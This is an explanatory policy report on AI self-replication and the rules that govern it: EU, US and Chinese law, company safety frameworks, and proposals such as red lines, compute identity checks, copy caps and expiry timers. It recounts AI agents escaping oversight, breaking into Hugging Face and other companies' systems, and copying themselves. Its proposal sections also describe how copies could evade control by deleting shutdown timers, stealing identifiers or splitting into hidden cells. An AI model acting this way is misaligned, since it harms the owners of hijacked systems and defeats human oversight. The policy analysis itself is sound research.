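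The reply is strongest for computers that somebody maintains. A model that can break into a television box now will still be able to in five years if the box gets no updates.

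## What do present laws and company rules say about replication?

Copies are hard to remove once they have spread, so the most useful rules apply earlier, to the companies that train the models. Several governments have written such rules since 2024, and the European Union's rules list self-replication as a risk. But none of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States makes anyone responsible for removing copies that have no operator.

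### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), such a model has systemic risk if it is one of the most advanced of its time or has an equivalent impact. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

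The EU AI Act mentions replication only in its preamble, where Recital 110 lists models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" among the risks to consider. A recital helps judges interpret a law but imposes no duties. The binding articles require developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not treat agents as a separate legal category, but the European Commission considers that the rules for models and AI systems apply to them too.

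The threshold probably misses the models that have copied themselves in experiments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B reaches the threshold at about 62 trillion tokens:

6 × 27 billion × 62 trillion ≈ 10^25 operations

Alibaba reported training Qwen3, an earlier generation, on 36 trillion tokens. Training the 27-billion-parameter model on the same amount would have taken about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the threshold. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests uses 10 billion of its parameters for each token, so it would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

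The Commission can still put a smaller model in the systemic-risk class. Its 2024 explanation says a model below the state of the art may pose systemic risk because of its reach, scalability or scaffolding, and a small model that copies itself well in a good harness seems to fit that description. But the Commission would have to decide this for each model, and by then anyone could already have downloaded the weights.

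Publishing a model's weights does not exempt the developer from the systemic-risk duties, but those duties mostly do not apply to people who download the model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that.

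### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

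The Code explicitly covers replication. Signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and gives self-replication as one possible cause. Under the Code, developers should also consider a model's ability to self-replicate and any tendency to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems.

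Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must work out how each risk could arise, test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. Outside experts must normally test the model too. Testers must be able to draw out at least as much of the model's capability as likely misusers could, which should prevent a poor harness from making a dangerous model look safe.

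The Code sets no limit on how good a model may be at copying itself. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and sends them to the Commission's AI Office. Two companies whose models set up working copies of themselves in 80% of trials could therefore reach different decisions about whether the risk is acceptable, as long as each could justify its own.

The Code's security rules require a signatory to keep an internal register of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights, much like a chemical company's inventory. The signatory must also set up alerts for copying to devices it does not manage, and run models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to make it harder for them to copy out their own weights. The Code counts AI models among the possible "insider threats" to a company, along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

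These security duties end when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They also do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights. The second exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model, but it makes less sense for a model that copies itself out, because the company would have copies that nobody chose to start, even if a better model was available elsewhere.

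Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. This expressly includes cases in which a model has taken its own weights out of secure storage. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack on 19 July, so the report would have been due by 24 July, 16 days after the first agent asked others for help. In 16 days, copies doubling every 1.5 days could multiply about 1,600-fold. The Anthropic break-in happened in January but went unnoticed until August, so the five days would have started in August.

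This rule may not cover agents that copy only their text files. The Code defines exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, "weights or associated assets" from secure storage, whereas an OpenClaw agent's personality file is stored on its user's computer. The developer of the agent's model might have to report a cyberattack if the agent broke into another computer, but not if the agent paid to rent a server.

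### The Commission's first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, request access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use these powers if talking is not enough.

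The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Companies can also be fined for refusing a request for information. ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* puts the maximum fine for OpenAI at a little under €400 million, based on the company's 2025 figures. The EU's cybersecurity agency also tests the most important models, but it had to wait months for access because the United States briefly stopped their export. An EU official told the news agency AFP that this could happen again.

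The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents as required but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

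In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover these incidents at all. It exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of such a model. By September, Google had disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test, partly by guessing login details. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that month that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extended, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers contested the Act's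 reach.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Act gives this reading some support, since its research exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI could answer that it had meant to test its agents in isolation, and that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one.

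The Commission has an easier argument about the remaining agents, which were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was already selling. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which requires companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market. Whether the rules cover a model before release matters for replication because a developer's most capable model may spend months inside the company first, and an escape during that time would produce the first copies to run without an operator.

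The Act also has a gap that remains however the research exemption is read. If a system escaped, the Commission could order the developer to reduce the risk and could fine it, but the developer would have no more power than anyone else over a stranger's computer running the system. The Act has no equivalent of EU member states' duty to end an unauthorised release of genetically modified organisms.

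There is also some doubt about how firmly the Commission will use its powers. An EU official told AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influenced enforcement. Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher quoted by ZDFheute, thinks the AI Office needs many more staff and more technical expertise. Pandit also warns that it is not always clear whether the developer or the user is liable when an agent attacks someone. Four members of the European Parliament from different parties have asked the Commission for a law on AI liability.

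### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, count it among the legal frameworks that address loss of control, but the law does not mention replication.

California's law applies to developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. If a company breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1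 million per violation.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of behaviour, such as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". An escaped model that copied itself would surely meet that condition. But if 100,000 copies on different continents each caused $20,000 of damage over a year, the total would be $2 billion, and a court would have to decide whether to count it as a single incident.

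Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft or escape of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that copied itself to a stranger's server and paid for its hosting, without hurting anyone, would trigger neither provision. It might trigger another provision, on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

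New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report an "escape of the model weights" that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final version largely follows California's text instead, but sets a stricter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

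Both states count publishing weights as releasing a model, so a large developer has to do the same paperwork as for a model it keeps on its own servers. The laws place no comparable duties on people who download the weights and run copies. Their thresholds exclude small models by a wider margin than the EU's, since a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 620 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^26 operations.

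### Voluntary rules in Washington

In September 2026 OpenAI was still urging Congress to pass mandatory rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in 2025, which Stix and colleagues also count as addressing loss of control. Existing federal guidance includes a voluntary risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recommends being able to shut down a system or intervene in it. The National Law Review points out that most such frameworks assume a person can observe a system and step in, and that nobody at OpenAI was watching when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

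The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The Associated Press reported that six large technology companies had signed it and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments concern how a company supervises itself, so they address replication only if its controls or auditor happen to cover it. They do not bind people who download a model.

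### China's governance framework

China's rules matter here because Chinese companies released the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests. A national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework warns that AI systems might in future acquire outside resources on their own, copy themselves, seek power and compete with people for control.

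This is as explicit as anything in the EU's Code, but the framework is guidance, so developers can ignore it without breaking the law. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China and focus on matters such as the content they produce. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, and they do not require a developer to test whether a model can replicate before publishing its weights abroad.

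| Rule | Names replication? | Whom it binds | Public weights | Copies with no operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, in a recital and in the Code | Developers of the most advanced models | Developer has duties, but security duties end at publication | Only through the original developer |
| California's SB 53 | No, only by implication | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, mainly large ones | Developer must publish its risk assessment | Developer may have to report an incident |
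| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, only by implication | Large developers | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| White House accord | Only by implication | Nobody legally; six companies signed | No duties for users | No |
| China's framework | Yes | Nobody legally | Guidance only | Warns of the danger, but gives nobody a legal duty |

### How three companies dropped their triggers

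Leading AI companies wrote rules on replication before governments did, and then relaxed them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It divided models into AI Safety Levels and required the stronger protections of level 3 for any model that showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. Anthropic set the threshold at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks.

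Version 2.0, from October 2024, made the ability a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger protections sooner, but this would not by itself require level 3. Air and colleagues report that version 3.0, from February 2026, removes autonomous replication from the level 3 thresholds.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new version, is consistent with their account. It covers four categories of catastrophic risk: two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by AI models. Anthropic says it concentrates on a few especially important threats. Replication is still partly covered, since Anthropic lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of eight routes to harm under sabotage.

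Anthropic's 2023 trigger depended on capability, so a model that could replicate would have needed more protection whether or not it ever tried. The sabotage assessment instead depends largely on what a model is inclined to do. Anthropic rated the risk as "very low but not negligible", partly because it did not believe Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals of its own. The model's high success rate in Palisade's tests doesn't contradict this judgement, because Palisade had told it what to do.

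Focusing on propensity is reasonable while a company controls its own models, but not once somebody has stolen the weights. Anthropic relies on its security to prevent such theft. Opus 4.6 already had level 3 protections, which include controls against weight theft, because of its knowledge of biology and chemistry. Dropping the replication trigger therefore made little practical difference for Anthropic's leading model, but it could matter for a model that is good at setting up servers and poor at biology.

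OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, was stricter still. It rated a model a "critical" risk if the model could support itself financially and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction, or if it could copy itself out despite the security measures in use at the time. OpenAI would then have had to reduce the risk before developing the model any further.

The second version, from April 2025, made "autonomous replication and adaptation" a research category. OpenAI studies the abilities in its research categories, but Air and colleagues write that replication "no longer gates releases". OpenAI explained that these categories could lead to severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for closer tracking, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

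Replication seems closer to qualifying as a tracked category now than it did in April 2025. Palisade and the AI Security Institute have shown that it can be measured, and it would be hard to remedy if nobody could remove the copies. The case is weakest on severity, because the only known copies have been in experiments.

OpenAI still tracks hacking skills, which a system needs if it spreads by breaking into computers. But measuring those skills is a poor substitute for testing replication. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4 always broke in but rarely produced a working copy, and a system that rents servers can copy itself without hacking.

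The difference affected how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, both tracked categories, to see what an attacker could achieve. It did not run the same test for replication, although people who download the weights can try retraining the model for that too.

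Google DeepMind made a similar change. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, one warning level covered models able to obtain resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The company removed this level in February 2025 and added levels for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control. The third version, from September 2025, extends this to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. An escaped model that made copies of itself would clearly interfere in this way, but the framework no longer has a separate warning level for the ability to make copies.

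All three companies thus stopped treating replication as a separate limit between October 2024 and February 2026, although models were getting much better at the AI Security Institute's replication tests. The companies can argue that they replaced a crude measure with better ones, since setting up a server is a routine task for a useful agent and hardly a sign of danger. But the old rules had a practical advantage, because outsiders can test whether a model is able to replicate more easily than they can check whether it has dangerous goals.

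In response to the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI has added rules that apply to all of its agents, whatever their abilities, and so would cover a model that is good at replicating. For example, every research job with agents now needs an approved safety case. But in September, Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Soares that current safeguards against AI threats were "entirely inadequate".

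## What further rules have been proposed, and would they work?

Under present rules, people who download a model have few duties, and nobody has to remove copies that have no operator. Demand for more regulation has grown. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day, around the start of December. Most proposals would put stricter rules on developers and operators, which would do little about copies that have neither. A few would also cover the hardware these copies need, or could fund compensation for the damage they do.

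### A ban on replication without approval

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and drew up a list of "red lines", limits that no AI system should ever cross. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concerns replication. It rules out any system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. It also covers a system that builds a different one at least as capable as itself. On the second day, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

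The ban is meant to restore the assumption that a hazard does not increase by itself. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show in advance that their systems would not violate the ban. Governments would register the most powerful models and training runs. Countries would get access to global markets only if their rules passed an international audit.

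In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, both non-profits, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. They want governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The signatories did not specify what the lines should be, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out. The organisers leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but their examples include a ban on systems "capable of replicating" without human authorisation.

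The definition matters because a ban on the capability would already cover Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in Palisade's tests. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a paper from Fudan researchers, claimed as early as December 2024 that two models had crossed this line. Z.ai signed the Global Call, and its model GLM-5.2 completed the whole chain in Anthropic's test, although it seems to have installed a smaller model instead of itself.

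The World Economic Forum (2025) describes the line as a ban on systems "engaging in unauthorized self-replication". Agents that can copy themselves would stay legal as long as they don't do so without authorization, which matters because setting up software on servers is part of what customers pay for. But developers would have to show that a system won't copy itself unasked, which is much harder to test than whether it can.

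Any such ban also has to allow for ordinary cloud software, which starts copies all the time without asking anybody. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software on many computers, can choose the number of copies with the formula

new number = current number × (current load ÷ target load)

rounded up to a whole number. If ten copies of a customer-service agent are running at 90% of capacity and the target is 60%, Kubernetes starts five more. Nobody approves those five individually, but the operator chose the target and set a maximum.

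A law could treat that as approval given in advance. The operator's approval is not enough, because someone who launches a worm also approves of its copies, so the law could also require consent from the owner of each new host. That would rule out worms, whose victims have not consented, but still allow a company to run extra copies on machines it has the right to use. Palisade's four-machine chain would have crossed IDAIS's line as worded, even though Palisade approved the chain and had rented every host, because nobody assisted the agents after the first prompt. Researchers who test for replication would therefore need an exemption.

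The ban would not stop criminals or stray copies, so it would mainly affect developers. The organisers of the Global Call argue that international bans can work even between rivals, and cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Inspectors can confirm that a tonne of nerve agent has been destroyed, but deleting a weight file doesn't prove that a model is gone, because there may be duplicates. The comparison works better for training leading models, which takes large data centres that are hard to hide.

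Governments have not agreed on any such red lines, and the campaign's deadline is the end of this month. The United States told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. All three leading developers have dropped replication as a separate limit, although the campaign's organisers cite companies' safety frameworks as proof that red lines are already coming into use.

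### Identity checks for rented hardware

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should check who their customers are, as banks have to. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce published a draft rule under which American cloud companies would verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would collect each customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also report foreign customers who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks.

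With identity checks, regulators could again assume a known operator, at least for copies on rented machines. The reporting duty would do much less about replication, because the presidential order behind it set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. A single H100 card running at its peak of about 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that. The identity checks had no such threshold, so they would have applied to a customer renting one card.

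Cloud companies objected that the checks would be expensive and drive foreign customers to competitors abroad. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that had asked for the reporting duty. The identity checks were based on an order Trump had signed in 2021, but the department appears never to have issued a final rule. Even if it had, the rule would not have required checks on American customers, so a copy using an American's account could have avoided them.

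AI safety researchers disagree about whether checks could ever keep rogue systems off rented hardware. In one online debate, the optimists accepted that it would be hard to stop AI systems making money from crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them paying for computing power, and that larger operations are easier to detect. The pessimists answered that a system could recruit people to buy graphics cards in shops, or to set up a fake AI start-up that orders them. Some countries might also keep their checks lax to attract business. One participant had rented three machines the week before without any identity check. Each had eight H100 cards, so together they could hold 24 copies of Qwen3.6-27B.

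The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The pessimists expected that the world could keep rogue systems from getting most of the supply of graphics cards. They doubted only that anyone could remove the systems completely, because the systems might split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells. If investigators have an independent 95% chance of finding each of 100 cells, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one escapes. However, the pessimists assumed that the cells would develop different security methods. That may be difficult for copies of one model, since a thousand of them all produce the same title for a short story. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so whatever exposes one cell could expose most of the others.

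Checks can also be useful without catching every copy, because copies that pay rent for their hardware multiply so slowly that modest losses could make their number shrink.

Consumer devices are a bigger gap. Gamers can buy a desktop graphics card without showing identification, and that card can run a compressed 27-billion-parameter model. A government could require shops to register buyers, but millions of cards are already in people's homes. Identity checks would do little about hijacked devices, because the owner did not start the copy.

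### Identifiers, copy limits and expiry dates

Other proposals would build controls into the agents themselves. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an AI agent should carry an identifier when it deals with websites, companies or other agents. The identifier could show which system the agent is based on, which copy it is and who is responsible for it, and could link to a record of past incidents. A digital signature would make the identifier hard to forge. If operators also registered their agents, a regulator would know roughly how many there were and whom to contact when one caused problems.

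An agent that escapes or belongs to a criminal would not register, but identifiers could still help investigators find it. Suppose a million lawful agents and a thousand stray ones are on a network. Random checks would find a stray agent only about once in a thousand tries. If 99% of the lawful agents carry identifiers, investigators can limit their checks to the 11,000 agents without one, and one in eleven of those is stray.

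Stray agents could respond by stealing an identifier or pretending to be human. An agent that takes over a lawful agent's computer might find the lawful agent's signing key there. Websites could demand proof that a visitor without an identifier is a person, but then everybody would have to give up some privacy. The EU's Code of Practice mentions model identification as a measure developers might use, but does not require it.

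Oleksiy Kostenko, who heads a laboratory on technology and law at Ukraine's National Academy of Legal Sciences, proposed in February 2026 that the law should cap how many copies of an AI system can run at once, according to the Ukrainian news site inshe.tv. He was responding to experiments in which agents under heavy load started more copies of themselves without being told to. Under his proposal, a system would have to explain why it needs another copy, and agents could not have full automatic control of servers. He also wants independent experts to test models under stress and publish the results.

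A cap would be easy to introduce because cloud software like Kubernetes already supports one. It would also make the hazard easier to measure, since an inspector could compare the number of running copies with the number allowed. But nobody knows what the cap should be. About 1,200 agents found each other in the Hugging Face incident, while a company might safely run 50,000 agents that can't communicate. A limit on how many agents can share a message board or a file store would probably be more useful than a limit on the total. Requiring explanations for new copies is less promising, since an agent could easily produce one.

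Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School was concerned about agents that keep running after everyone has forgotten them. In a 2024 article for *The Atlantic*, he suggested that agents should have a standard way of winding down, with limits on their running time, number of actions or impact.

The growth model shows how powerful an expiry date could be. With the rate estimated for household devices, each copy makes about 0.46 new copies per day. If every copy stopped after two days unless a person renewed it, the reproduction number could be no higher than

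0.46 × 2 = 0.92

and the population would die out without anyone having to find a single copy.

Requiring shutdown timers works only if every copy keeps its timer. The timer is part of the harness, and anyone who has the weights can run them in a harness without one. Identifiers and copy limits can be left out in the same way, so all three rules bind only operators who cooperate. An agent that can install a model on an unfamiliar machine can probably also delete the timer from its own settings. This only has to happen once, because the copies with timers would shut down while the one without would keep multiplying.

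A limit built into the hardware would be harder to avoid. In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security described data-centre chips that would need a regularly renewed licence to work fully. Such a chip would stop running an unlicensed copy, whatever harness the copy used. But manufacturers would have to build the mechanism into new chips and make it withstand tampering, and it would not affect cards already sold.

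### Tests before weights become public

Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator could require developers to test for replication before publishing them. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to show their national authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross the red lines. French President Emmanuel Macron wants audits and certification in advance, "roughly as we do with toys" (quoted in Focus.ua's *ИИ нужно проверять, как игрушки*).

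Toy regulation may not be the best template for AI rules. European toymakers can usually certify their own products if official standards cover all the relevant dangers. Otherwise, an outside laboratory must examine the products. No official standard covers self-replication, so the same rule would require an outside laboratory to examine every AI model.

The laboratory would need to give the model a good harness and remove its tendency to refuse, since users can do both. It would also need many more trials than researchers have used. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed in all 25 runs in which it did not refuse. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is below about 12%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take 300 failures in a row.

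Even a 1% success rate may be too high if a copy can make many attempts. A copy that makes n attempts before somebody removes it, each with a chance p of success, produces n × p new copies on average. With p = 1%, the population grows if the average copy makes more than 100 attempts. A good test would therefore estimate this average, the reproduction number, on realistic targets, not just the success rate on one. The estimate would depend on how well people protect their computers, and could change after publication.

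There is still a serious case for letting developers publish model weights. People can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending private data to a company, and adapt it to languages and purposes that large developers neglect. Researchers can examine it directly, as Palisade did when it tested self-copying. Open models also protect users from the decisions of a few companies and governments. For example, the American export stop would not have delayed the EU's cybersecurity agency if the agency had had its own copy of the weights.

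Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view that July, advising the government to monitor open-weight models and be ready to act, but not to restrict them yet. By this standard, blocking the release of a model that copies itself no better than Qwen3.6-27B would achieve little, because anyone who wants such a model can already get one.

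Judging each model by its marginal risk allows small increases to add up. If every new model is allowed to be 10% better at spreading than the best one available, each release looks harmless, but after ten releases the best model can be 2.6 times as good. A fixed limit avoids this, but it also blocks some models that would have added very little danger. The argument for a limit is stronger for models well beyond anything now public than for those that only match what is already public.

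A national rule would also miss models published abroad. The models that spread best in Palisade's tests came from Alibaba, a Chinese company. A European or American testing requirement would have applied to them only if it was a condition of sale there, and people could still have downloaded the files. Neither China nor the United States requires a replication test before weights become public, and the EU's requirements cover only the largest models.

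### Strict liability and insurance

Strict liability makes whoever carries out a dangerous activity pay for the damage it causes, even if they were careful, so the person suing doesn't have to prove carelessness as they would in a negligence case. The European Parliament called in 2020 for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The American law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should treat training and using the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, and that lawmakers should require developers to carry insurance.

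Strict liability would be a clear improvement for cases where a company runs its own agents. Ramos writes in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that the Hugging Face attack raises "fundamental questions about accountability, liability and mechanisms for redress". Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was negligent, only that OpenAI's agents caused the damage. OpenAI would also have more reason to watch its tests closely, since it could not avoid paying by showing that its precautions were normal for the industry.

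Liability gives companies less incentive to prevent harm when victims cannot trace the damage to them. Suppose a $5 million security measure would prevent $20 million of expected harm. A company that always has to compensate victims will buy it. If victims can prove the company's responsibility in only one case out of ten, the measure saves $2 million in expected compensation, so the company won't buy it. Courts could correct this by awarding ten times the damage in the cases victims can prove, but the company might not have enough to pay. Weil proposes awarding extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

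Supporters of red lines object that compensation comes too late for a disaster nobody can reverse. Fast Company (2025) reported that Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, who helped organise the Global Call, wants proof in advance, not just liability after the harm. This is a good argument against liability alone, but a country can require proof in advance and also impose liability, as most do for chemical plants.

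Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money to pay victims, and insurers might insist on good security before selling a policy. But insurers would face common-cause failures. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim, expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, more than 20 will occur in one year less than once in 500 years, so $200 million in reserve is nearly always enough. If the insured companies all use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer has no claims in most years and then, about once a century, 1,000 claims worth $10 billion. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

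Neither strict liability nor insurance pays anyone if the owner can't be found. Other industries use shared funds to cover such cases. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of hit-and-run drivers with money it collects from all motor insurers. The United States has a fund, financed largely by a tax on oil, that pays to clean up spills even when no one can identify the ship. Lawmakers could set up a similar fund for AI, paid for by developers or by companies that rent out computing power. Careful companies would object to paying for damage that careless ones cause, and foreign developers who release weights for free might not contribute. The oil fund works partly because the Coast Guard has the authority to clean up spills. A fund for stray AI copies would need an agency with similar authority over other people's computers.

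The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022, which did not include strict liability, and dropped it in 2025. In November 2026 governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*, 2026), but they have not yet decided how.

### Sharing alarms across borders

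That promise was part of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Macron presented on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. According to ABC Color, the evaluations will cover loss of control, developers will provide ways to shut down their models, and the signatories will strengthen early warnings of serious incidents.

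Industrial-safety regulation assumes that a hazard is at a known site, and early warnings between countries would help when it isn't. Copies can reach several countries in an afternoon, as Palisade's did, but an authority that knows what a copy looks like can tell the others what to search for. If copies double every 1.5 days, a country warned three days earlier has a quarter as many to deal with.

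CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak, and the text sets no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Alibaba and Z.ai, whose models have come closest to spreading by themselves, are also not on the list of signatories. The promised shutdown mechanisms would not work on model weights that others have downloaded.

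Seven weeks earlier, Finland and Norway had launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders of more than 20 countries and organisations backed it, but the leaders of the United States and China did not. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), the call asks for shared reporting of serious incidents and for UN members to explore a new institution. The institution would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The ability to replicate would be a natural threshold, but the call names none. The call is also not binding, and governments would still have to negotiate the details, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

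On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version of the agreement refers to AI.

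The channel could matter more than the Paris Call because nearly all the leading models come from the US and China. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that it would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). He described the channel as one the two governments were still setting up. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that they also plan to exchange methods for testing models before release.

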